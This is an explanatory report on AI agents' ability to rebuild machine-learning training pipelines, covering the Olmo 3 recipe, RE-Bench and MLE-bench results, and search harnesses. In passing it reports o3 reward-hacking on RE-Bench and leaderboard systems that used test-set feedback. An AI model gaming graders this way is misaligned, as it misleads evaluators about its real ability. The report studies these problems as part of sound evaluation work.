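# How well current AI systems can rebuild machine-learning training pipelines

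## What does a training pipeline consist of, and what would rebuilding one require?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. A model can have from hundreds of millions to more than a trillion of them. A training pipeline is all the software that turns raw data into finished weights. It includes code to clean the data, define the network, spread the work over many chips, save progress, and test how well the model works. Until recently, engineers wrote nearly all of this code by hand. Language models now write much of it too, usually as agents that run commands on a computer, read the results, and continue until the task is finished.

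Anyone estimating how fast frontier training could restart after a halt needs to know how far AI agents can replace the engineers who build training pipelines. A law or an agreement might stop training and the teams disperse, or a group might have chips and money but never have had such engineers. In either case, the time to a working pipeline depends partly on what code existing models can write, and also on chips, power and data. Both groups could start from the open-source frameworks and the few complete recipes that are already public. Rebuilding mostly means getting public code to run well on a particular cluster, and then replacing whatever the former team never published.

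### From raw text to finished weights

One of the complete recipes comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage behind a family of language models, and the institute also released the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, about 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units). By contrast, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), releases with public weights often lack the data mixture, filtering pipeline, training order and logs, so anyone rebuilding from them has to work those out again.

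Pre-training, the first stage, teaches the model to predict large amounts of text, and for Olmo 3 most of that text came from the web. The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents. They wrote rules to remove spam sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.7 billion documents. Three rounds of deduplication (exact copies, near-copies, then repeated passages inside pages) reduced that to 9.7 billion, and the team wrote its own tool for the first two rounds. Renting the machines for the filtering cost only about $11,300. It is harder to know which rules help. Of one set the team borrowed from an earlier project, only two improved the data in tests.

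The team then sorted the web pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To decide how much of each source and topic to include, it trained many small models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and fitted a regression to predict which mixture would score best.

A tokeniser turns the chosen text into numbered tokens. Here the team reused its previous model's tokeniser, which derives from one of OpenAI's. A different tokeniser would split the text differently, so engineers could no longer compare the loss (the model's average prediction error) with that of earlier runs, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). In it, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, describes how it made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters.

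The model code specifies the network's layers (64 in the larger Olmo 3 model) and what each one computes. Engineers rarely design it from scratch. Qwen's architecture was based on that of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2's on that of DeepSeek-V3. According to Hugging Face, this is because other organisations have already found the failure modes of a proven design, while a team that starts from scratch has to find them itself.

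Training repeats one step many times, about 650,000 for the larger Olmo 3. In the forward pass, the network makes its predictions. The backward pass then computes how a change in each weight would alter the error, and the optimiser uses these results, called gradients, to update the weights. All of this runs on the GPU as kernels, small programs that each perform one computation. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on many chips, ranks four ways of producing kernels, from slowest to fastest: plain PyTorch (the standard Python library for machine learning), automatic compilation, the language Triton, and CUDA (Nvidia's own programming system). Triton is also harder to write than the first two, and CUDA is the hardest. Most engineers use kernels written by others. The Olmo team combined automatic compilation with custom kernels for a few operations, and reached about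 41% of the chips' theoretical speed with the larger model.

A model of this size does not fit on one chip. In the usual number formats the weights, gradients and optimiser state take 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes for 32 billion parameters, and an H100 holds 80. Engineers have four main ways to split the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a different share of the training batch.
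- Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices inside each layer, and needs very fast links between the chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, at the price of some idle time.
- Expert parallelism spreads out the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of them.

The Olmo team needed only data parallelism for pre-training, using a variant that keeps 16 copies of the model and spreads each over 64 chips. Finding a fast layout takes trial and error, and Hugging Face ran more than 4,100 experiments on up to 512 GPUs to map the options. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. One problem with SmolLM3 was a tensor-parallelism bug that made training worse without stopping it, and the team restarted the run after a trillion tokens.

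The learning rate sets how large each adjustment is, and choosing it takes more tuning than coding. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose to a peak of 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve towards a tenth of that. The 7-billion-parameter version used half the peak rate and half the batch size.

Because machines fail, the code also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights and optimiser state from which a run can resume. The Olmo code writes them in the background so that the GPUs keep working. Figures from Ettinger and colleagues suggest that roughly a fifth of the main stage's GPU time went on crashes, restarts and slower running earlier on. The stage took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the speed the run had reached by its end, the 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours.

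Mid-training continues on a smaller, selected body of text, in this case 100 billion tokens, much of it mathematics and code. Post-training then uses example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is updated according to the reward for each attempt. RL needs a different kind of software because one part of the cluster generates attempts while another updates the weights. For the larger Olmo model, 20 machines generated attempts and eight trained, and the eight were still idle three quarters of the time. The two parts also run on different engines, which give slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the engineers had to add a correction to the update rule. Much of the other work was scheduling, such as starting a new answer as soon as an old one finishes and loading new weights without stopping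 the generators. The improved software cut an RL run of the 7-billion-parameter model from about 15 days to six.

Evaluation code is used throughout the pipeline because nearly every choice described so far depends on it. Small trial models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so the Olmo team measured the probability a trial model gave to the correct answer, and dropped some tests whose results were mostly noise. Hugging Face tells engineers to reproduce other models' published scores before they trust their own evaluation code. All this trial and error takes a lot of compute. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face counted 161,280 GPU-hours of experiments and debugging, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A group that copies a published recipe can skip much of this work, but it can skip less the more its chips and model differ from the original.

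### How large the job is

A rule of thumb gives the computation that a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. Training a model with 560 million parameters on 11.2 billion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 560 million × 11.2 billion, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, roughly what an H100 achieves with efficient code, needs about 26 hours, and eight of them need a little over three. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token passes through count. The estimate also leaves out the compute used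 to generate attempts during RL.

The same formula gives about 10²⁴ FLOPs for the larger Olmo 3, about 28,000 times as much. The threshold for a general-purpose model in the EU's guidelines falls between the two, at 10²³ FLOPs, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A model with a billion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The amount of code also grows with scale, though less steeply. Willison (2025) describes nanochat, a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers everything from the tokeniser to a chat window in about 8,000 lines. Training takes four hours on a rented machine with eight H100s, costs about $100, and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. Production frameworks, the maintained codebases that organisations use for real training, are mostly much longer. According to a comparison published by Hugging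 Face, TorchTitan has 9,000 lines, Nanotron 66,000, DeepSpeed 194,000 and Megatron-LM 269,000. The extra code supports more kinds of model and parallelism, but beginners find DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM hard to extend and debug.

The number of people needed has fallen. BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, took dozens of contributors a year of work on the training software, tokeniser and data. Hugging Face now estimates that two or three people with enough compute can pre-train a model like Llama 3, with a few more needed for post-training and other specialities. That estimate comes from an experienced team that had already built its own framework, and newcomers would probably need longer. It still suggests that public code had removed much of the labour before agents took on any of it.

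### How researchers test an agent

A test has to specify the code an agent starts from, its budget of time and hardware, a reference solution (the human-made answer to compare with) and a scoring rule. The agent is a model inside a harness, the program that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A pre-training task in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual arrangement. The agent receives a basic version of nanoGPT, a small public training program, along with 8 million documents, four Nvidia GB300 GPUs and 12 hours. It has no internet access but may choose any architecture and model size. The score is the trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on 4,007 documents the agent never sees. The reference solution is the recipe of an earlier Olmo model, which the researchers ran in Megatron-LM for the same 12 hours on the same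 hardware.

Such tests need guards against reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For instance, a model that had access to later words would get an excellent perplexity, so Zhou and colleagues also test whether it can generate the endings of 500 private passages, where that access doesn't help.

Scores from different benchmarks do not mean the same thing. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 85 tasks built from real training and serving code. On tasks that ask for more speed, an agent that only matches the human engineers scores zero. If the reference solution makes the code r times as fast and the agent makes it s times as fast, an agent that beats the reference scores ln(s/r) / ln(r), up to a maximum of 1. If the engineers made the code 1.5 times as fast, for example, the agent scores 0 at 1.5, about 0.45 at 1.8, and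 1 at 2.25. Tasks that ask for a new feature give full credit if every test passes and none otherwise. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, report the agent's result beside the reference's and treat a tie as evidence that the agent could have done the engineers' job. An agent can therefore score low on Φ-Bench with work that many teams would accept.

### Five kinds of work

The jobs that make up a rebuild differ a great deal in difficulty. In rising order of demand, they are:

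1. Improving a small training script. The code already works, it fits in a file or a few, and each change shows its effect within minutes or hours.
2. Reproducing a published method. The agent starts from a paper and has to write the code, including details that the paper leaves out.
3. Building a working system from minimal code. In another task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent gets a bare RL framework and must build the rest of what it takes to train a coding model, down to the division of GPUs between generating and updating.
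4. Changing a production framework such as Megatron-LM or verl, a library for RL. The agent has to find its way around a large codebase that other people wrote, and leave the rest of it working.
5. Keeping a very large run alive. Hundreds or thousands of GPUs work together for weeks, hardware fails, and a wrong diagnosis can cost days.

The order is rough, since a strong agent may find it easier to write its own clean system than to alter a quarter of a million lines of someone else's. But success at one kind of work is weak evidence of success at the next, so each needs its own evidence. All eight models that Ding and colleagues tested did worse at features that span a repository than at single kernels, although both tasks belong to the same field of engineering. Evidence is thinnest for the very large runs, because nobody can afford to repeat one as a test. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues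 allows at most 16 GPUs for four hours, or 64 GPU-hours, whereas the main stage of Olmo 3 took nearly a million. A test that small cannot reveal a fault that appears only after a week on a thousand chips.

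## How do AI agents compare with human experts on day-long research-engineering tasks?

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), short for Research Engineering Benchmark, compares agents directly with people on the first kind of work, improving a small training script. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. People and agents tackle the same seven machine-learning engineering problems in the same environment with the same time budget. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

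### The seven tasks and their scores

Neev Parikh, a co-author of the benchmark, explained its design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The team wanted people to make some progress early, since it would learn little from scores of zero, but not to reach the maximum within eight hours. They avoided problems whose answers a model might know from online tutorials. The tests also had to be affordable, so no task uses more than eight GPUs, and one needs none.

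| Task | Starting result | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a fine-tuning script | 272 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Write a faster kernel | 4.76 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Repair a model with shuffled embeddings | loss of 10.5 | loss of 2.8 |
| Build a text predictor without division or exponentiation | loss of 7.64 | loss of 4.6 |
| Use small training runs to choose settings for a larger one | score of 0.24 | score of 0.84 |
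| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot with RL | wins 54% of comparisons | wins 85% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the language Rust | solves 0% | solves 13% |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. With these lists in the wrong order, the model is almost useless, and the agent has to recover as much of the model's ability as it can. The task of choosing settings is a small version of what the Olmo team did with its trial models. The agent may run experiments of up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and must find the best network width and number of training steps for a run 50 times as large. The Rust task involves only prompts and a harness for an older model, with no training.

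The fine-tuning script and kernel tasks are the closest to pipeline work. The script uses LLM Foundry, a public training library, to train a model on 1,000 examples, and the agent has to make it run faster without changing its behaviour. An engineer would measure where the time goes, remove unnecessary work and check that the trained model still comes out the same. In a run of under five minutes, loading the model and preparing the data can matter as much to the total time as the training steps.

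The kernel task is to write a Triton program that computes a prefix sum, in which each output is the sum of all the inputs up to that point. A GPU is fast because thousands of threads work at once, but the dependence on earlier inputs makes this work hard to divide among them. The usual solution is to split the input into blocks, compute running totals within each block in parallel, and then add to each block the sum of all the blocks before it. Much of the remaining time is spent moving data to and from memory, so a good kernel does that as rarely as possible.

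Nobody can average seconds, losses and win rates, so the researchers put every task on one scale, on which the starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

For the two speed tasks, the result is the natural logarithm of the time. If an agent cuts the fine-tuning script's time to 160 seconds, its score is (ln 160 − ln 272) / (ln 94 − ln 272), which is −0.53 / −1.06, or about 0.5. Measured in plain seconds, it would have covered 63% of the distance from 272 to 94. With the logarithm, equal proportional savings earn equal credit, so each halving of the script's time adds about 0.65, and an agent that beats the reference scores above 1. An agent that only matches the human engineers scores 1 here but would score zero on the speed tasks of Φ-Bench.

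### The results in 2024

Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to Wijk and colleagues. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across several attempts. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the benchmark has no data on what one person could do in four days.

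Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, said that people needed time to get into a task and achieved little in the first two hours, but then kept improving. He said agents made progress almost at once but later tended to get stuck in loops.

An agent that gets stuck gains little from more time but a lot from a fresh start. Researchers can therefore spend an agent's eight hours on 16 runs of half an hour instead of one long run, and keep the best result. If a single run reaches a certain score with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs reaches it is

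1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 independent runs succeeds is about 81%. Repeating runs and keeping the best result requires runs that take little time and compute, and a reliable way to pick the best one. A fine-tuning script that finishes in minutes meets both conditions. But no team could pre-train a model like Olmo 3 sixteen times and keep the best copy, so an agent's performance on a single attempt matters more for the longest jobs in a pipeline.

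According to Labenz, the leading models of late 2024 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts over eight hours. Taking the best of several independent runs raised their ranking significantly, but not to the level of the top experts. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) places DeepSeek-V3 at the 24th percentile on six tasks, about level with Claude 3 Opus.

### Where the test stands now

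By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing about 97% of its runs, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a copy of METR's published run logs. Opus 4.5, which METR had measured two months earlier, passed 62%. Among other recent models, GPT-5.2 passed 35% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25%. The later of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when the benchmark came out, passed 9%.

The pass mark for each task is the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). This is probably easier to reach than the score of the reference solution, which only a quarter of the expert attempts matched. A pass rate also doesn't show how far a model fell short of the mark or exceeded it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has a pass rate of zero in the Stanford table, although it had done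 as well as the weaker experts.

In an analysis from March, METR (2026) gave separate pass rates for four of the tasks:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot with RL | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Choose settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with shuffled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR's current suite still includes only five RE-Bench tasks, these four and one other, so it lacks at least one of the two closest to pipeline work, the fine-tuning script and the kernel. Opus 4.6's score almost certainly comes from those five tasks, because METR tested the model after adopting the current suite. The score is therefore weaker evidence about speeding up training code than it first appears.

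The size of the jump from Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. Opus 4.5 passed every run on the fifth task, which would put its average over all five tasks at about 40%, well below Stanford's 62%. The Stanford figure may include runs from before January, when METR (2026) announced changes to its tasks and to the software that runs them.

Because the tasks are public, a model might have seen their answers in training (contamination). METR keeps some of the solutions in password-protected files, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, and METR considers the scores legitimate. The model seems to be unusually good at problems like these, where the aim is to improve a number as much as possible. When METR left out its public tasks, the model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it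 has a 50% chance of completing) fell by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench.

Reward hacking is a better-documented problem. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on another set of METR's software tasks, perhaps because it could read RE-Bench's whole scoring program. METR checks for successful hacks and excludes those it finds, but it may miss some.

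Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers five of the seven tasks, including the fine-tuning script and the kernel. It omits the two that need internet access, the chatbot and the Rust problems. The company allowed 16 attempts of two hours each and counted the best, except on the task of choosing settings. It used the average for that task because the agent cannot see its own scores and so could not pick its best attempt.

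According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, slightly above the human reference solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.27 in February 2026. On the fine-tuning script, one of the two tasks that matter most for a training pipeline, the newer model cut the runtime from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human solution. Google calls this double the human score, but on METR's logarithmic scale the score is about 1.6.

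Yet in the Stanford table, the same Gemini 3 Pro passes only 35% of its runs. The two sets share only three tasks, which explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from the scoring, since METR counts every run and Google mostly counts the best of 16. A group with spare GPUs could also run an agent many times and keep the best result, but without a trustworthy score to pick it by, the group would get results closer to METR's figure.

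Opus 4.6 scores so near the top that the pass rate can no longer distinguish between stronger models. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure without a fixed pass mark, the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which human and AI effort produce the same progress on a problem. Researchers find it by measuring how an agent's result improves as they spend more on running it, and estimating what the same money would achieve in human labour. Agents make more progress than people on budgets below that amount, and less on budgets above it. The 2024 RE-Bench results had a similar crossing point, measured in time, at a little under eight hours. An expenditure horizon would be more useful than a pass rate to a group deciding whether to hire engineers, because it accounts for the costs of both agents and people.

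### What a near-perfect score proves

On METR's current task suite, an agent in a single run now nearly always does at least as well as the average expert did in a day. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A group rebuilding a pipeline would have plenty of jobs like these, such as fixing a slow data loader or cutting a kernel's unnecessary memory traffic.

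But Google still places Gemini 3.1 Pro below the level at which it would raise an alert about automated research, so that level must be well above the human reference solutions. Google describes RE-Bench as a "narrow subset" of what AI researchers do, and reasons that a model with low scores on it is unlikely to speed up AI research much. A high score doesn't show that a model would speed up research, because the model could still lack other skills the work needs.

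Each task gives the agent a number to improve, and on most tasks the agent can quickly find out whether a change helped. An engineer on a real pipeline often has to notice that something is wrong before there is any number to improve. For example, the parallelism bug in SmolLM3 caused damage without stopping the run.

To look for the effect of such conditions, Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but as of early 2025 they were improving about as fast on those as on the tidier ones.

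The hardware is also small. Eight GPUs fit in one server, so an agent never has to spread a model over many machines or recover when one of them fails. The larger run in the task of choosing settings takes 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about a two-millionth of the compute used for the larger Olmo 3 model. A model that passes has shown that it can extrapolate from small runs to a larger one that is still small, but errors that hardly matter over a factor of 50 could be serious over a factor of thousands.

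Finally, the agent inherits very little code. The fine-tuning script depends on a large public library, but the agent has to speed up only that script, and no colleagues have to maintain the result. METR points out that most real work relies on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with an existing codebase, and suggests thinking of its human completion times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

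People who know a codebase can work on it much faster than people who don't. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. So if an agent can do a task of this kind that takes a contractor eight hours, a maintainer might finish the same task in under two.

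This is a good reason for a laboratory whose team is still together to discount the RE-Bench results, since its engineers already know their own code. A group that has lost its engineers or never had any should discount the results less, because anyone it hired would also be new to the code and would need time to learn it before working as fast as a maintainer.

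## What do machine-learning competition results show?

Unlike RE-Bench, which gives an agent code that already runs, a machine-learning competition supplies only a problem and some data, so the agent has to write the whole training program itself. In October 2024, OpenAI released *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a test built from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where organisations publish a data set and teams compete to train the model that predicts best. The tasks include detecting whale calls in sound recordings and finding traces of ink in ancient scrolls.

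For each contest, the agent receives the description, the training data and the test inputs without their answers. It has 24 hours and one Nvidia A10, a modest GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. It must train a separate model and submit that model's predictions as a file. It may not look up solutions online or write predictions from its own knowledge. A checking tool reports whether the file is valid, but not how well it scores.

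The researchers graded each contest's difficulty by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time. They put 22 contests at under two hours, 38 at two to ten hours, and 15 at more than ten. The 22 easiest form MLE-bench Lite, a version that costs less to run.

### How a submission wins a medal

The main score is the share of attempts that win a medal of any colour. The grader places each submission on the contest's final human leaderboard and applies Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on how many teams took part:

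| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In one Lite contest, teams build a model that spots cacti in aerial photographs. About 1,220 teams entered, so gold goes to the first 12 places (10, plus 0.2% of 1,220), silver goes down to 61st and bronze to 122nd. The metric is the probability that the model ranks a random picture with a cactus above one without. According to *MLE-World* (2026), 150 teams tied at a perfect 1.0, so the cutoff for all three medals is 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal, although it beats 87.7% of the teams.

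Medals can therefore be a misleading measure of which agent is better. On 17 contests, *MLE-World* found that one agent won gold twice as often as another, although it produced fewer valid submissions and ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average.

The comparison with people is also inexact. Kaggle contestants often had weeks or months to work, while agents can use methods invented after the older contests ran. OpenAI had to make new test sets for many contests because Kaggle often keeps the original answers private. Still, a high medal rate is hard to achieve, since only nine people had ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle contests.

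### How search harnesses work

In the original tests, the choice of harness mattered as much as the model. With GPT-4o, the AIDE harness won medals in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% for two general-purpose harnesses. Those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle contests, kept prompting the model for improvements until it reached the 24-hour limit or had 500 programs.

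AIDE treats the job as a search through possible programs:

1. The model drafts several complete training programs.
2. The harness runs each one and records its score on validation data, a part of the training data that the program holds back.
3. If a program crashed, the model gets the error message and tries to fix it. If it ran, the model may get a request to improve it.
4. Each new version becomes a branch of a tree, and the harness chooses where to continue.
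5. When time runs out, the harness submits the version with the best validation score.

Drafting, fixing and improving are the operators, and the rule in step 4 is the search policy. A greedy policy always continues from the best program so far. An evolutionary policy keeps a population of programs and varies the better ones. Monte Carlo tree search also returns to branches that it has hardly explored, typically by choosing the branch with the highest value of

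average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the parent program, n the number to the branch, and c a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose that N is 100 and c is 0.1. A branch that averages 0.80 over 60 visits gets 0.83, and one that averages 0.78 over five visits gets 0.88, so the search tries the weaker but less explored branch next.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) varied the operators and the search policy separately. The best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), most of the improvement came from the operators, because more elaborate policies brought little benefit with AIDE's original set. *FML-bench* (2026) similarly found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search on its 18 research tasks. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements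 were easy to find, and broader search where they were rare.

Using a stronger model with an old harness improves results surprisingly little. On the 15 hardest contests, the older harness AIDE won medals in 11.7% of attempts with o1-preview, OpenAI's leading model in 2024. *MARS* (2026) reports that with Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year later, AIDE won medals in 17.8% of attempts and produced a valid submission in only 56%. The newer MARS harness reached 37.8% with the same Gemini model. Each contest accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the 6-point gain from the model could be chance, but the 20-point gain from the harness probably isn't.

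Much of what a newer harness adds is preparation. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first lists what might limit performance, searches the literature for remedies, and then tests one change at a time. In a controlled comparison on the Lite contests, the first complete program from a plain coding loop won a medal 12% of the time. Looking up methods beforehand raised this to 29%, and the full diagnosis raised it to 58%. The harness in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), which saves lessons from earlier runs, won medals in 9 of the 22 Lite contests on a first pass and in 17 after several rounds, though part of that gain may come from repeating the same contests.

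A good harness also makes small models useful. In *MLExpert* (2026), a model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token won medals in 47.0% of Lite attempts with a specialised harness, compared with 36.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. The 47.0% result nearly equals the best in the NeurIPS study, so a group without access to the leading models could still automate a good deal of this kind of work.

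### From 17% to more than 70%

The best agent of October 2024, o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Later systems on the full set of 75 contests did much better:

| Date | Harness and model | Time and hardware | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 24 hours, one H200 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 12 hours, one V100 | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours, two RTX 4090s | 56.4% |
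| March 2026 | AIBuildAI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 hours, one A100 | 63.1% |
| June 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 hours, one H200 | 65.3% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent, same models | 48 hours, one A100 | 76.0% |

The table leaves out the highest figure on the public leaderboard, 77.8%, which a system called Disarray reached in February 2026. Disarray combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leaderboard marks the entry for "known leakage" because Disarray's developers disclosed that the system had used feedback from the test set.

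A harness normally has to choose its final program by validation score, and it sometimes chooses wrongly. If it gets the test score after every attempt, it can discard any program that does badly on the hidden answers. When the GitHub user hundredwz (2026) submitted LoongFlow, another system that worked this way, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, a second user objected that this amounted to training on the test set. The longer such an agent runs, the more it learns about the answers, which no Kaggle contestant can do. The benchmark's maintainers later moved Disarray and LoongFlow to a separate table.

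That separation depends mostly on what developers disclose. A user who reviewed the published code reported that two systems still in the main table, Kapso and Famou-Agent, had also used test results. Kapso stopped a run as soon as the grader reported a medal. Famou-Agent appeared to use the test score to choose which programs to develop further, although its team said it used only separate validation data. Chen and colleagues include both in their comparison, even though they meant to leave out submissions with test-set feedback.

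The maintainers also list four contests whose public files give away answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome. These four contests can account for up to 5.3 percentage points of the medal rate, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries. The maintainers plan to release a corrected version.

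In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) says that submissions to the leaderboard have been on hold since 24 April 2026. The post reports 20 medals in 22 contests, from a single run. But its list replaces an official Lite contest, on New York taxi fares, with an easier-looking one in which the agent won gold. The agent won no medal for taxi fares, which warlockee attributes to a grading error. On the official list, it would have 19 medals in 22 contests, or 86%.

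The best current figures without known test-set feedback are therefore 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours. AIBuildAI-2, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, had already reached 70.7%. Chen and colleagues ran their system once with each time limit, and the 48-hour run won only four more medals (57 instead of 53), so some of the difference may be luck. None of the systems they compare on MLE-bench uses a model as strong as Claude Fable 5, and a new run with the best available model would probably score higher.

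Small differences between systems mean little, because their hardware ranges from one old V100 to two H100s and some of them search the web. *Praxist* (2026) compares only systems run on its own hardware, and keeps them separate from the public leaderboard because its entries follow different conventions. The rise from 17% to more than 70% is far too large for such differences in setup to explain, though it reflects changes in models, harnesses and hardware together.

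### Had the models already seen the solutions?

Kaggle's contests are public, and winners often explain their methods in its forums, so a model may have seen solutions in training. Chan and colleagues ran two tests for this contamination, both with GPT-4o. In the first, they measured the model's familiarity with each contest by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts. A model relying on remembered solutions should do better on familiar contests, but they found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

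The researchers then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the contest's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Given the statistical error, the test could have missed an effect of about two percentage points, a quarter of GPT-4o's score. A separate program compared the medal-winning code with up to 50 public solutions per contest and found no plagiarism, but such a program can't detect a borrowed strategy.

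These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which were trained on more data and may have memorized it better. Several newer harnesses also search the web for methods while they work. A search for the best approach to an old contest could easily turn up advice based on the winning entry, even if the agent never opens that entry. This help from published solutions matters less for a group rebuilding a pipeline than for the benchmark, since the group could look things up too, but it matters more for the parts of a pipeline that nobody has published.

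### Which parts of a pipeline the contests cover

The competitions test skills needed to build a training pipeline. An agent has to clean and load data, choose a model, run experiments within a time limit, and find out why a model performs badly. The Olmo team sorted web pages by topic and quality, which is a classification problem much like those on Kaggle. Predicting from small trial runs which mixture of data will work best also resembles a Kaggle problem. Current agents could probably do much of this work when the goal is a measurable score.

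But the contests supply clean data and, like RE-Bench, a fixed metric, and real projects often lack both. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, 2026) tested AIDE and two other harnesses on complete medical-imaging challenges, with models including GPT-5. Most submissions ranked at the very bottom against human experts because the agents lacked medical knowledge and engineering skill. Those models are now old, but models of the same generation were already winning medals in a third of Kaggle contests.

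As on RE-Bench, nobody has to maintain the agent's code. The grader scores only a file of predictions, so an agent can win a gold medal with messy code.

The benchmark also doesn't require an agent to split a model across chips. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU and found no attempt to use it in the logs they read. GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU. Newer agents may well use both GPUs.

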